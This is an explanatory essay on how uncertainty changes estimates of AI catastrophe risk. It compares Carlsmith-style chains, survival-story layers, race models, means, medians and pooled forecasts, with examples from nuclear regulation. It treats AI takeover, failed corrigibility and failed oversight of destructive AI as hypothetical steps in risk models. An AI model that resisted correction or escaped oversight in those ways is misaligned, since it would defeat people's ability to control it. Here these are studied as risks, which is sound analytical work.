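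For each model, the researchers reported the mean loss with AI divided by the mean baseline loss, along with the middle half of the distribution. In the ransomware model, the human experts' mean was above that middle half, so more than three quarters of the simulated losses were below the mean. A lognormal distribution's mean is above its middle half when its 95th percentile is more than about nine times its median.

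The human experts also predicted much larger increases than the language model, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two gave similar probabilities, but the language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Its simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, which isn't good evidence that they were right. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports similar agreement on a broader question, with answers from AI researchers varying five times as much as answers from language models.

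Researchers still use language models for these estimates because few people know both AI and the relevant field, and their time is expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, cites research in which language models produced starting distributions that were informative but unreliable in some respects. Human experts' ranges have problems too. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, and found a correlation of 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another.

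They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Damage per attack probably has a long upper tail, and they doubt that people giving a range can estimate it by instinct.

### What has to go right, or wrong

The cybercrime models and the Carlsmith chain all multiply the probabilities of the events required for harm to occur. A model could instead multiply the probabilities of the events required for humanity to survive, and adding uncertainty would then have the opposite effect on the median risk.

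Suppose survival requires six things, each equally likely to have a probability of 30% or 90%. The numbers are the same as in the earlier six-step example, so the chance of survival has a mean of 4.7% and a median of 2%. The chance of catastrophe therefore has a mean of 95.3% and a median of 98%.

| Form of the model | Catastrophe if every factor is exactly 60% | Mean with factors at 30% or 90% | Median with factors at 30% or 90% |
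|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs all six | 4.7% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Survival needs all six | 95.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% |

The skew appears in the probability of whichever outcome the model calculates by multiplication. In both rows, uncertainty does not change the mean but moves the median towards the outcome that was already more likely. If the first row showed that uncertainty makes the world safer, the second would show that it makes the world more dangerous.

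The two rows are based on different assumptions about the world, although the MTAIR project calls the difference between them a framing effect. Rewording the Carlsmith chain changes nothing, because "six things must go wrong" means the same as "we survive if at least one of six things goes right", and subtracting every simulated probability from 100% gives identical results. But if three of the six things go well and three go badly, humanity survives in the first row and not in the second.

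Nate Soares argues for something like the second row, because he thinks many routes lead to catastrophe. Many groups are working on AGI, and a failure by any one of them might be enough. To prevent that, somebody would have to build an aligned AGI and then quickly use it to remove the danger from everyone else's systems. In his view, disaster happens unless a series of things goes right.

Bates replied that Soares would ideally have attached probabilities to the steps of his argument. Such models seldom include numbers, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom. The lack of numbers makes the argument harder to test, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. A stronger objection, which the MTAIR project discusses, is that a list of things that must all go right rules out muddling through. Humanity got past earlier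 threats without first securing a clear path to safety, and it might do so again in ways nobody has listed.

Some models combine both forms. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the probability of doom as

$$p_1 p_2 p_3 + p_1 p_2 (1 - p_3)\,p_4$$

Here $p_1$ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and $p_2$ the chance that AI then takes over. The other two are the chances that the takeover is disastrous because alignment fails or because corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) fails. If all four are independent and each is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, the formula gives a mean of 30% and a median of 25%, whereas multiplying all four gives a mean of 13% and a median of 7%. Allowing either failure to cause disaster, instead of requiring both, more than doubles the mean and brings the median much closer to it.

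### Four survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025) start from the ways humanity might survive. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) summarises their four "survival stories".

- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
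- **Oversight.** People can reliably detect and disable systems that have such destructive goals.

These work like layers of protection, and doom requires all four to fail. Using T, C, A and O for the four successes and ¬ for "not", the probability of doom is

$$P(D) = P(\neg T)\,P(\neg C \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg A \mid \neg T, \neg C)\,P(\neg O \mid \neg T, \neg C, \neg A)$$

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the risk of catastrophe is 6.25%. Although the model is about survival, it multiplies the probabilities of the failures that lead to catastrophe, as Carlsmith's does, so uncertainty lowers the median risk. If each layer's chance of failing is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the mean risk stays at 6.25% but the median falls to 0.8%.

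Grossi objects that the layers depend on each other. Some oversight methods would use aligned AI to watch other AI, so they wouldn't be available if alignment failed. He splits oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. Once alignment has failed, oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of 50%, and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. That is a 50% increase from 6.25%, although he describes it as roughly a third. Adding another kind of oversight that depends on a ban raises the probability to 10.4%.

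His numbers are slightly inconsistent. He assumes that alignment guarantees the kind of oversight that uses aligned AI, so that kind should be at least as likely as alignment, but he gives it 25% and alignment 50%. The correction also doesn't apply to someone who imagined alignment failing before giving oversight 50%, because the formula uses that conditional probability. But it's easy to give each layer 50% without imagining this, and then 6.25% is too low.

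The list of survival stories may also be incomplete. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest adding an extra layer for other stories. If that layer also has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom halves to 3.1%. But Grossi points out that if the layer contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability would drop to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many unknown stories to count, so he doubts there is any sensible basis for a number or even a range.

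Allowing for unknown routes to disaster would have a much larger effect in the other direction. An independent 50% chance of catastrophe by some route that the four layers don't block would raise the total from 6.25% to 53%.

### Alignment and catastrophe in either order

In a second essay, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, Bates argued that people studying AI risk spend too much effort on parameter values and too little on the form of their models. He had searched online forums and found only one published model with an explicit structure, Carlsmith's. He missed at least one earlier academic model, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016).

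The Carlsmith chain contains no dates, so it can't represent a world in which AI would eventually have caused a catastrophe but researchers solve alignment first. To show that structure matters, Bates turned the chain into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. Whichever comes first decides the result. He assumed AGI before 2070 and fixed the probability of each step at its average from his survey, so that any change would come from the timing.

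The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, about a third. Bates noted that quite a lot of that probability had moved to other disasters rather than to good outcomes. In the same model, delaying AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

Here uncertainty changes the probability of catastrophe because the result depends on which of two dates comes first. In the survey, the median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for alignment was 2060. A model that uses only those medians always puts alignment after catastrophe. If the dates instead follow independent bell curves centred on 2055 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 15 years, alignment comes first 41% of the time.

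The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Bates drew the times at random from different respondents, which can create orderings that nobody believes in. Suppose one person expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2045, while another expects them in 2070 and 2075. Both think alignment will come too late, but one of the four possible combinations pairs the first person's alignment date with the second person's catastrophe date, so alignment comes 25 years early.

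Some respondents may also have allowed for a timely solution in their answers about how hard alignment is, in which case the race counts that possibility twice. The model assumes that solving alignment ends the risk completely. Soares would reject that, because he thinks somebody must also stop everyone else from building an unsafe system.

### Averaging over several models

An analyst who isn't sure which model is right can average the models' results, weighting each by the credence given to that model. This is the law of total probability again, and it assumes that exactly one of the models is right. The table applies it to the two six-factor models above, one in which catastrophe requires all six conditions and one in which survival requires all six.

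| Credence that survival needs all six | Overall probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 22.8% |
| 50% | 50% |

Even a 20% credence in the second model raises the result almost as much as linking all six steps perfectly, which gave 26.6%. Using only the Carlsmith chain in effect gives models like Soares's a credence of zero.

Averaging the models' estimates makes sense only if they are for the same event. Carlsmith's 5% accounts for the chance that nobody can build the relevant systems by 2070, while Bates's 6.7% assumes that AGI arrives by then and leaves out deliberate misuse.

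Equal weights can also mislead, because some models are only versions of others. Carlsmith and his ten reviewers supply eleven sets of numbers for one chain. If an analyst adds a single model in which survival needs six things and weights all twelve equally, the added model gets a credence of 8% only because fewer people have put numbers on that view. Dividing the credence first between model structures, then between the sets of numbers within each, would be better. The MTAIR project aimed to treat conflicting models as competing experts, but its published version contains only the Carlsmith chain and the outside views.

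Averaging also does not remove the problem of unknown models. If an analyst gives the Carlsmith-style model a weight of 80% and leaves 20% for the possibility that no listed model is right, the total risk could be anywhere from 3.7% to 23.7%, depending on the risk if no listed model is right.

It helps to show each model's results as well as the average. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale of increasingly detailed risk analysis. The most detailed level is a family of curves that show the probability of different levels of harm and the analyst's confidence in those probabilities. With one curve or set of curves for each model, readers could see whether most of the disagreement came from the parameter values or the model structure.

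### What parameter ranges cannot reveal

Widening the ranges in a model can't account for a route to disaster that the model leaves out. Carlsmith's fourth step requires AI systems to cause over a trillion dollars of damage before they take over. Participants in the MTAIR workshop thought this fitted badly with some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes such cases as a separate term, adding the risk that doesn't pass through a specified catastrophe, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment, to the risk that does. If this added risk were 4%, Carlsmith's estimate would rise from 5.1% to 9.1%.

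A single step can also cover several different situations. Carlsmith's third step can be true even if some developers have built aligned systems, which might help defend everyone else. Anyone estimating the later steps has to average over worlds with and without such defences, worlds where smaller disasters have provoked a strong response, and worlds where dangerous AI appears too suddenly for anyone to react. Two people may both answer 40% while imagining different mixtures of these worlds. Some workshop participants suggested splitting the third step into whether anybody builds misaligned systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones.

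Ranges also don't show how attempts to reduce the risk might change it. Grossi imagines an early AI accident that leads to a ban. Funding for research dries up, but somebody eventually builds powerful AI anyway, and the methods for overseeing it are out of date. In the survival-story formula, "no effective ban" covers both a world where nobody tried to ban the research and one where people tried and failed. If oversight would work 50% of the time in the first world and 30% in the second, a range of 30% to 50% looks like uncertainty about one number, but the difference depends on whether governments try to ban the research.

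Asking people directly for the total risk lets them count routes that a model omits. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 1,321 AI researchers asked this way gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. But a direct total doesn't show which routes a person counted, so a modeller can't use it to work out what to add.

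## Which single number to use as the probability

A simulation produces thousands of probabilities, but somebody deciding whether to accept a bet, buy insurance or fund a precaution usually needs a single number. Bates's simulation gave 1.6% by the geometric mean of the odds and 9.65% by the mean, and he thought both were defensible. For a single event, the arguments for the mean are much stronger.

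### Three derivations of the mean

Write P for the uncertain probability of an event and m for the mean of its distribution. Suppose a bet pays w dollars if the event happens and costs l dollars if it doesn't. If the analyst knew that P was equal to p, the expected gain would be

$$p\,w - (1-p)\,l = (w+l)\,p - l$$

The bet's expected gain is linear in p, so averaging it over the distribution of P replaces p with the mean, m. The bet is fair when m = l/(w+l). Two analysts with the same mean should therefore accept and refuse the same bets, even if one has a very wide distribution and the other uses a single value.

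The second derivation uses a scoring rule, which is a formula for marking forecasts once the outcome is known. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. Under the log score, someone who states q scores ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, so scores are negative and the best ones are close to zero. The expected score is

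$$E\big[P\ln q + (1-P)\ln(1-q)\big] = m\ln q + (1-m)\ln(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best forecast:

$$\frac{m}{q} - \frac{1-m}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = m$$

If the mean is 25%, a forecaster who states 25% expects a logarithmic score of −0.56, and one who states 9% expects −0.67. The Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), also favours stating the mean. Its expected penalty is m(1 − m) + (q − m)², where m is the mean and q is the stated probability, and this is lowest when q equals m.

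The third derivation concerns a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. This bettor is cautious, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Maximising expected log wealth also maximises the geometric mean of wealth, so one might think the bettor should take a geometric mean of the probabilities as well. But suppose the bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth on a bet that pays b dollars for every dollar staked. The expected change in log wealth is

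$$m\ln(1+bf) + (1-m)\ln(1-f)$$

which is highest at

$$f = m - \frac{1-m}{b}$$

If this is negative, the bettor should stake nothing. The only feature of the distribution in the formula is m. Caution, like any other attitude to risk that works through the value of outcomes, changes the value the bettor places on each outcome but not the probability they use to weight it.

The calculation also applies to precautions, which matters for human extinction because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. If a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk whatever the value of P, it lowers the overall probability of catastrophe by m/10.

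These derivations cover an event that happens once or not at all. If the same unknown probability governs several events, the analyst may need the mean of a different quantity. Toby Ord, a co-author of the 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, gives the example of an institution whose yearly chance of failing is either 10% or 0.1%, with equal credence. The probability that it will fail next year is the mean, 5.05%. The institution will last 10 years on average in one case and 1,000 in the other, so its expected lifespan is 505 years, not the roughly 20 years given by 1/0.0505. An analyst should calculate the quantity that the decision depends on for each possible value of P, then take the mean of the results.

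### Two examples with coins

The commenter from the FTX Foundation tested the two averages on a game with two coins. The player wins if both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, which the player considers equally likely. The probability of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. The geometric mean of the odds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.49}{0.51}} = 0.0985$$

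which converts to a probability of 0.0985/1.0985, or 9.0%. (The comment gives 9.85%, which is the odds and not the probability.)

Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. With a 25% chance of winning, the player gains $5 on average. Using 9% instead gives an average loss of $11, so someone who used that figure would refuse the bet. If 1,000 players each take the bet with a second coin picked at random from the two kinds, about 250 will win a total of $20,000 and the other 750 will lose $15,000. The group gains $5,000, or $5 per player, which matches the result for 25%. The log-wealth bettor would also accept, staking 6.25% of their wealth.

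In the commenter's other example, a fair coin determines whether a second coin has a 99% or a 1% chance of landing heads. The probability of heads on the second coin is 50%. The geometric mean of the probabilities gives about 10% for both heads and tails, so it can't be used as a betting probability. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50%.

The geometric mean of the odds gives the right answer there only because the two cases are mirror images. Suppose instead that a danger has a 90% chance of carrying a 50% risk of death and a 10% chance of carrying a risk of only 10⁻²⁰. The mean risk is 45%. The geometric mean of the odds is 1^0.9 × (10⁻²⁰)^0.1, or 0.01, which gives a risk of about 1%. That is far too low when there is a 90% chance that the risk is 50%.

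### Probabilities that have to add up

A 2021 forum essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, makes a more general objection to the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. Three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the probabilities gives each event 33.3%. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 97.4% instead of 100%.

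A reader of the essay replied that the three results could be scaled up until they add to 100%. The author answered that the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C. Someone asked only about A would say 32.5%, and someone asked about all three would say 33.3% for A, even though the experts' opinions were the same.

The discrepancy is small here, but it grows when the forecasts are more extreme. It affects risk estimates because analysts often add up the probabilities of separate routes to the same disaster. If a catastrophe can happen in two mutually exclusive ways, its mean probability is always the sum of the two means, whether or not the uncertainties are linked. Neither the median nor the geometric mean of the odds has this property in general.

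### How nuclear regulators chose

Nuclear engineers ran into the same problem with medians. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chances and consequences of accidents at US nuclear plants, and reported medians with ranges of uncertainty (Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche, 1981).

The Atomic Energy Commission regulatory staff's review of the draft *Reactor Safety Study* (1974) estimated that using medians instead of means for accident-sequence probabilities introduced an error of about a factor of two "in the optimistic direction". An error of that size doesn't require extreme uncertainty, since a lognormal distribution has a mean twice its median when its 95th percentile is about seven times the median. The reviewers also thought that other assumptions had made the estimated frequency of core meltdown much too high, so correcting only the medians would have moved that estimate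 further from what they considered realistic.

Analysts usually described uncertain probabilities by their medians, then added these across accident sequences to get the chance of a core melt, or across reactors to get the risk to society. *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Lewis, 1985) explained that this was wrong in principle, because the sum of the medians is not generally the median of the sum, and showed that the error is substantial when the uncertainties are large.

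For example, suppose 100 reactors each have a lognormal accident frequency whose 95th percentile is ten times its median. If the median is one accident in a million years, adding the medians gives 100 accidents per million years, while adding the means gives the expected total, 266. If the uncertainties are independent, high and low values largely average out, and the true total is very likely to be well above 100. If all the reactors share one unknown frequency, 100 is the correct median for the total, but the mean is still 266. An analyst who adds means gets the right expected total without knowing how the uncertainties are correlated.

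In a later study, NUREG-1150, NRC presented the frequency of core damage as a distribution and marked its mean, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles. But an agency that has to approve or reject a proposal also needs a rule for comparing a distribution with a limit. In *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (RG 1.174, Rev. 3, 2018), NRC tells plant owners who want to change the terms of their licence to use mean values in the initial comparison with the guide's numerical guidelines.

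Those guidelines treat an increase in the frequency of core damage as very small if it is below one in a million per reactor per year. For increases between one in a million and one in 100,000, the owner also has to show that the plant's total frequency is reasonably likely to be below one in 10,000. An increase with a median of 0.7 in a million and a mean of 1.4 in a million counts as very small by its median but not by its mean, so the choice of average can determine how much the owner has to prove.

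The guide's stated reason for using means is how the NRC developed the guidelines, which doesn't settle the theoretical question by itself. The NRC considers mean values adequate for parameter uncertainty, but asks owners to deal separately with doubts about the model and with risks the model leaves out. It also describes the boundaries between categories as approximate and leaves itself room to use judgement.

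Some rules use both the mean and the median. A US nuclear waste regulation, reproduced by J. J. Keller, requires at least 95% statistical confidence in both for the estimated radiation doses. If both must stay below the same limit and the distribution has a long upper tail, the mean is harder to keep below it.

### Combining several people's forecasts

The best case for the geometric mean of the odds comes from the different problem of combining forecasts from several people. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends it as the default, partly because it has performed well in practice. Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several methods on forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of the odds beat both the mean and the median. In another analysis of about 850 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average log penalty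 (lower is better) was 0.409, compared with 0.417 for the median and 0.438 for the mean.

Sevilla also points out that the mean loses most of the information in an extreme forecast. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with access to private information gives it 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, and would barely change if the insider had said 0.01%. The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%, which is more sensible if the insider's lower figure reflects stronger evidence.

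One reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested a version of this idea by simulation. Simulated experts watched the same information arrive over time, but each stopped at a random moment and reported the probability at that point. The more extreme reports tended to come from experts who had watched longer, and averaging the log odds beat averaging the probabilities.

However, an extreme probability doesn't always reflect better information. In the essay's example, two experts predict the exact results of 20 coin tosses. One gives every possible sequence about a one-in-a-million chance, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The first expert's figure for that sequence is far more extreme, but only the second claims to know something remarkable about the coin.

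The essay's author also suggested that the geometric mean of the odds may have done well in the tests because the forecasters were underconfident. It usually gives a probability further from 50% than the mean does, so it will do better whenever forecasters as a group are underconfident. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident in the site's early years, although they later became much better calibrated.

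Ord's main objection to the geometric mean of odds is that it can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 if it succeeds. One expert thinks the risky option has a 10% chance of succeeding, and another thinks 0.1%. The mean, 5.05%, values the risky option at about 25, and the geometric mean of the odds values it at about 5. Now suppose the second expert's estimate is one in a billion, and the prize is 500,000. The geometric mean still values the risky option at about 5, which is less than the certain 10, while the mean values it at about 25,000. It would be absurd to turn down the risky option if there is a reasonable chance that the first expert is right.

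Sevilla agreed that the mean is right if one of the experts is correct and nobody knows which. He still thought the geometric mean was better when each expert has already weighed everything they know, including the views of others, but said the exchange had made him less confident. Another reader defended extreme forecasts, arguing that when a well-calibrated person says one in a billion, they probably have very strong evidence. So the dispute is largely about how far to trust extreme forecasts.

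No average of the forecasts can be right in every case, because the answer also depends on what information the forecasters share. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two experts find independent evidence that leads each of them to 25%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1/3, so together they reduce the odds from 1 to 1/9, which is a probability of 10%. If everyone had started at 10%, the same two forecasts would mean that each expert's evidence had tripled the odds, and the combined probability would be 50%. The mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds both give a probability of 25% in either case.

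Pooling is therefore quite different from averaging over one person's uncertainty. In the two-coin game, 1% and 49% follow from two possibilities, one of which is true, and the player has already given each possibility a credence. They are not reports from two observers with separate evidence to combine. Sevilla's own later advice is to use the mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other, as they do here.

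A survey like Bates's is harder to classify. His respondents may have had separate evidence, so it is reasonable to see the task as pooling. Bates wondered whether his simulated products were still forecasts or had become more like possible outcomes. If the aim is to pool forecasts, it makes more sense to pool each person's own total than products that mix different people's answers. The geometric mean of the odds gives 23.2% for the totals respondents stated directly and 2.3% for the totals found by multiplying each person's own answers, and choosing a method of averaging doesn't settle which totals to use.

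If the products instead represent possible worlds, as Bates described them, the probability of catastrophe is their mean. The FTX Foundation commenter proposed pooling people's estimates of each step with geometric means, then putting a distribution around each pooled value and taking the mean of the final product. This is reasonable if the pooled value is a median. If it is already meant to be the event's probability, the added spread wrongly raises it, as it would for one person's credence. For example, forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 10% pool to about 1%, but a logit-normal distribution with that median and the same spread in log odds has a mean of about 4%.

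### When to use the median

The median is the best guess at an uncertain quantity if an error twice as large is twice as bad. Raising a guess slightly moves it closer to every value above it and further from every value below it, by the same amount. The expected error is therefore smallest when the quantity is equally likely to be above or below the guess. In the chain of six steps at 30% or 90%, the median of 2.0% is by this standard the best guess at the probability an analyst would give after learning the true value of every step.

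That is a forecast of an opinion, and the same standard works badly for the event itself. If a forecaster states q and the penalty is the distance between q and the outcome, the expected penalty is

$$m(1-q) + (1-m)\,q = m + (1-2m)\,q$$

When m is below 50%, the expected absolute error is smallest at q = 0. Someone who believed an event had a 25% chance would get the best expected score by reporting 0%, so absolute error is not a proper scoring rule for probabilities.

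A median is also useful for describing a typical case. Suppose the hundred slips in Drake's lecture recorded the lifespans of a hundred actual civilisations. The median, 100 years, would be the lifespan of an ordinary one. But the number of civilisations existing at any moment would depend on the mean, ten million years, because the one that lasted a billion years would still exist long after the others had disappeared. The Drake equation therefore needs the mean for L, even though hardly any civilisation in the example has a lifespan close to it.

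Forecasters also use medians to guard against careless answers. One reader of the 2021 essay imagined asking ten people for the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The median is one in 100 million, but the mean is about one in 100, which would make an ordinary ticket look like a very good investment.

Another reader described a case with the same numbers in which the median fails. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within the next year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine calculate how likely the sequence is to occur by chance and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart. In the lottery case, background knowledge is a good reason to discard the odd answer,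 and the mean of the other nine is then one in 100 million, the same as the median.

### The mean and the upper tail

The mean's main weakness is that it can depend heavily on the highest values, which analysts often know least about. For three independent lognormal factors whose 95th percentiles are ten times their medians, the mean of the product is 19 times its median. If the 95th percentiles are 20 times the medians instead, the median of the product stays the same, but the mean rises to about 145 times the median. Few experts could say confidently which spread was right.

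The mean's sensitivity to extreme values is much less of a problem for probabilities, because they can't exceed 1. Changing the values in the top 1% of a distribution of probabilities can move the mean by at most one percentage point, which hardly matters if the mean is 25%. A count like Drake's N has no such limit, so a 1% chance of a trillion civilisations adds ten billion to the mean.

For the same reason, one careless answer among 42 can move the mean by at most 2.4 percentage points, but there is no such limit on how far it can move the geometric mean of the odds.

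For small probabilities, the ceiling gives less protection, because one percentage point may be many times the whole estimate. Suppose an analyst is 99% confident that a risk is one in a million, but has a 1% credence that it is 10%. The mean is 0.1%, a thousand times the more likely value. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in a million, but only because the 10% possibility barely affects it, even though that possibility accounts for nearly all the danger. The mean is still the right probability for someone with those credences. But if the 1% credence should have been 0.1%, the mean is almost ten times too high, so an analyst who reports it should also say that it depends on that credence and explain why they chose it.

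## Decisions that need the whole distribution

Two people whose distributions have the same mean should accept the same bets on a single event. They may still have good reason to act differently if they can investigate before choosing, if the danger returns every year, or if a precaution would work only in some cases.

### Finding out before acting

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is either 1% or 19%, with equal probability, so the mean is 10%. The catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safeguard that removes the risk completely costs 5 units. The expected loss without the safeguard is 10 units, so someone who has to decide now should buy it.

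If they could first find out which risk is the real one, they would buy the safeguard only at 19%. At 1% they would go without, for an expected cost of 1. The average over the two cases is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, which is 2 less than before. That saving is the value of information. If C(a, P) is the expected cost of action a when the risk is P, then

$$\text{value of information} = \min_a E\big[C(a,P)\big] - E\big[\min_a C(a,P)\big]$$

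If the risk had been a known 10%, the information would be worth nothing, because there would be nothing to find out. The table shows the same calculation for the three ways of splitting a 10% risk that came up in the debate over Bates's survey.

| Possible risks | Expected cost if acting now | Expected cost if finding out first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equal chance | 5 | 5 | 0 |
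| 1% or 19%, equal chance | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% (one time in ten) | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Even when the distribution is wide, information is worth having only if it could change the decision. If the risk is either 1% or 19%, a safeguard is worth buying in both cases when it costs less than 1 and in neither when it costs more than 19. Information is most valuable, at 4.5, when the safeguard costs 10 and the buyer would otherwise have no reason to prefer either choice.

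*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. Bates thought the information could be worth trillions of dollars because it might spare us from building protections we don't need, which assumes somebody would otherwise build them. In the example, we buy a safeguard that costs 5 by default, and information saves money by showing when to drop it. If the safeguard costs 15, we don't buy it by default, and information is again worth 2, but because it shows when to buy. If the world is doing little about AI risk, most of the value would come from discovering that the risk is high.

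Real studies can also be wrong, and even a modest error rate can greatly reduce their value. Suppose a study of the 1%-or-19% danger gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever case is true. After a reassuring result, the risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 19% = 4.6%, which is just low enough to justify skipping a safeguard that costs 5. The study is therefore worth only 0.2, a tenth of the value of a perfect study. If it is right less than 78% of the time, the risk stays above 5% even after a reassuring result, so the buyer would take the safeguard anyway and the study is worthless. Delay also reduces a study's value. If a tenth of the danger falls in the time the study takes, and nobody is protected meanwhile, the value of a perfect study drops from 2 to about 1.

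### Facing the same risk repeatedly

Now suppose the danger comes back every period with the same unknown risk, either 1% or 19%. The chance of surviving ten periods is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, in the low case and 0.81¹⁰, or 12%, in the high case. The average is 51%, whereas a known risk of 10% per period would give 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

| Periods | Chance of surviving them all, known 10% risk | Chance of surviving them all, 1% or 19% | Risk in the next period after surviving, 1% or 19% |
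|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 59% | 65% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 30% | 1.0% |

The risk in the last column falls although the world isn't becoming any safer. Survival is much more likely in the low case, so each period that passes without a catastrophe raises the credence in that case, from 50% at the start to 88% after ten periods. After n periods, the risk in the next one is

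$$\frac{E\big[P(1-P)^n\big]}{E\big[(1-P)^n\big]}$$

Biologists and economists have used the same mathematics to study delayed rewards. If a reward may never arrive and the hazard rate is known and constant, its value should fall exponentially with the delay. But in experiments, people discount as if the hazard rate were lower further in the future. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this can be reasonable if the rate is constant but unknown. If the rate has an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). With a mean of 10% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 9%, compared with 0.005% if the rate is known to be 10%.

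Interest rates behave in the same way. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) proposed that when the future interest rate is unknown, distant benefits, such as those of limiting climate change, should be valued by averaging the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today) rather than the rates. If $1 million is due in 200 years and the continuously compounded rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the money is worth about $135,000 today at 1% and less than a dollar at 7%. Its average value is about $68,000, which corresponds to a single rate of about 1.35%. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only $335. As the horizon lengthens, the equivalent rate falls towards the lowest possible one, because compounding makes the value at every higher rate negligible by comparison.

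The economist Christian Gollier later objected that averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite result, with an equivalent rate that rises towards the highest possible one. Survival estimates don't have this problem, because the chance of surviving ten periods is a probability and the law of total probability determines how to average it.

Both results require the unknown rate to persist. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, found that uncertainty greatly lowers the discount rate for the distant future when interest rates are highly correlated over time. In the repeated danger example, if the risk in each period were independently 1% or 19%, with equal probability, the chance of surviving ten periods would return to 35%.

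For AI, the main doubt about treating survival as reassuring is whether the risk stays the same from one generation of systems to the next. Ten harmless generations are good evidence of low risk if it does, but if the eleventh is far more capable, its risk may have little to do with theirs. If the catastrophe is extinction, it is also disputed whether our own existence counts as evidence, as in debates about the Fermi paradox. The 51% figure doesn't depend on that dispute, since an analyst can calculate it in advance.

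Low-risk cases also dominate the expected length of the future, as they did for Ord's institution. At a constant risk p per period, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/p periods, or 10 periods if the risk is known to be 10%. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average wait is 52.6 periods, and 50 of those come from the 1% case. If the risk has a 90% chance of being 0.1% and a 10% chance of being 99.1%, the average wait is about 900 periods.

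Removing the risk for a single period is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. It prevents a catastrophe with probability p and saves a future that lasts 1/p periods on average, so it adds one period in expectation. Permanently halving the risk, however, adds 100 periods if the risk is 1% per period and only about 5 if it is 19%. The average gain is 52.6 periods, compared with 10 for a known risk of 10%. Someone choosing between a temporary precaution and a permanent reform therefore needs the whole distribution, because the mean alone would make the reform look about a fifth as valuable as it is.

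### What a precaution can change

If a precaution removes the fraction k of the risk, and k may differ between cases, the overall risk falls by

$$E[kP] = E[k]\,E[P] + \mathrm{Cov}(k,P)$$

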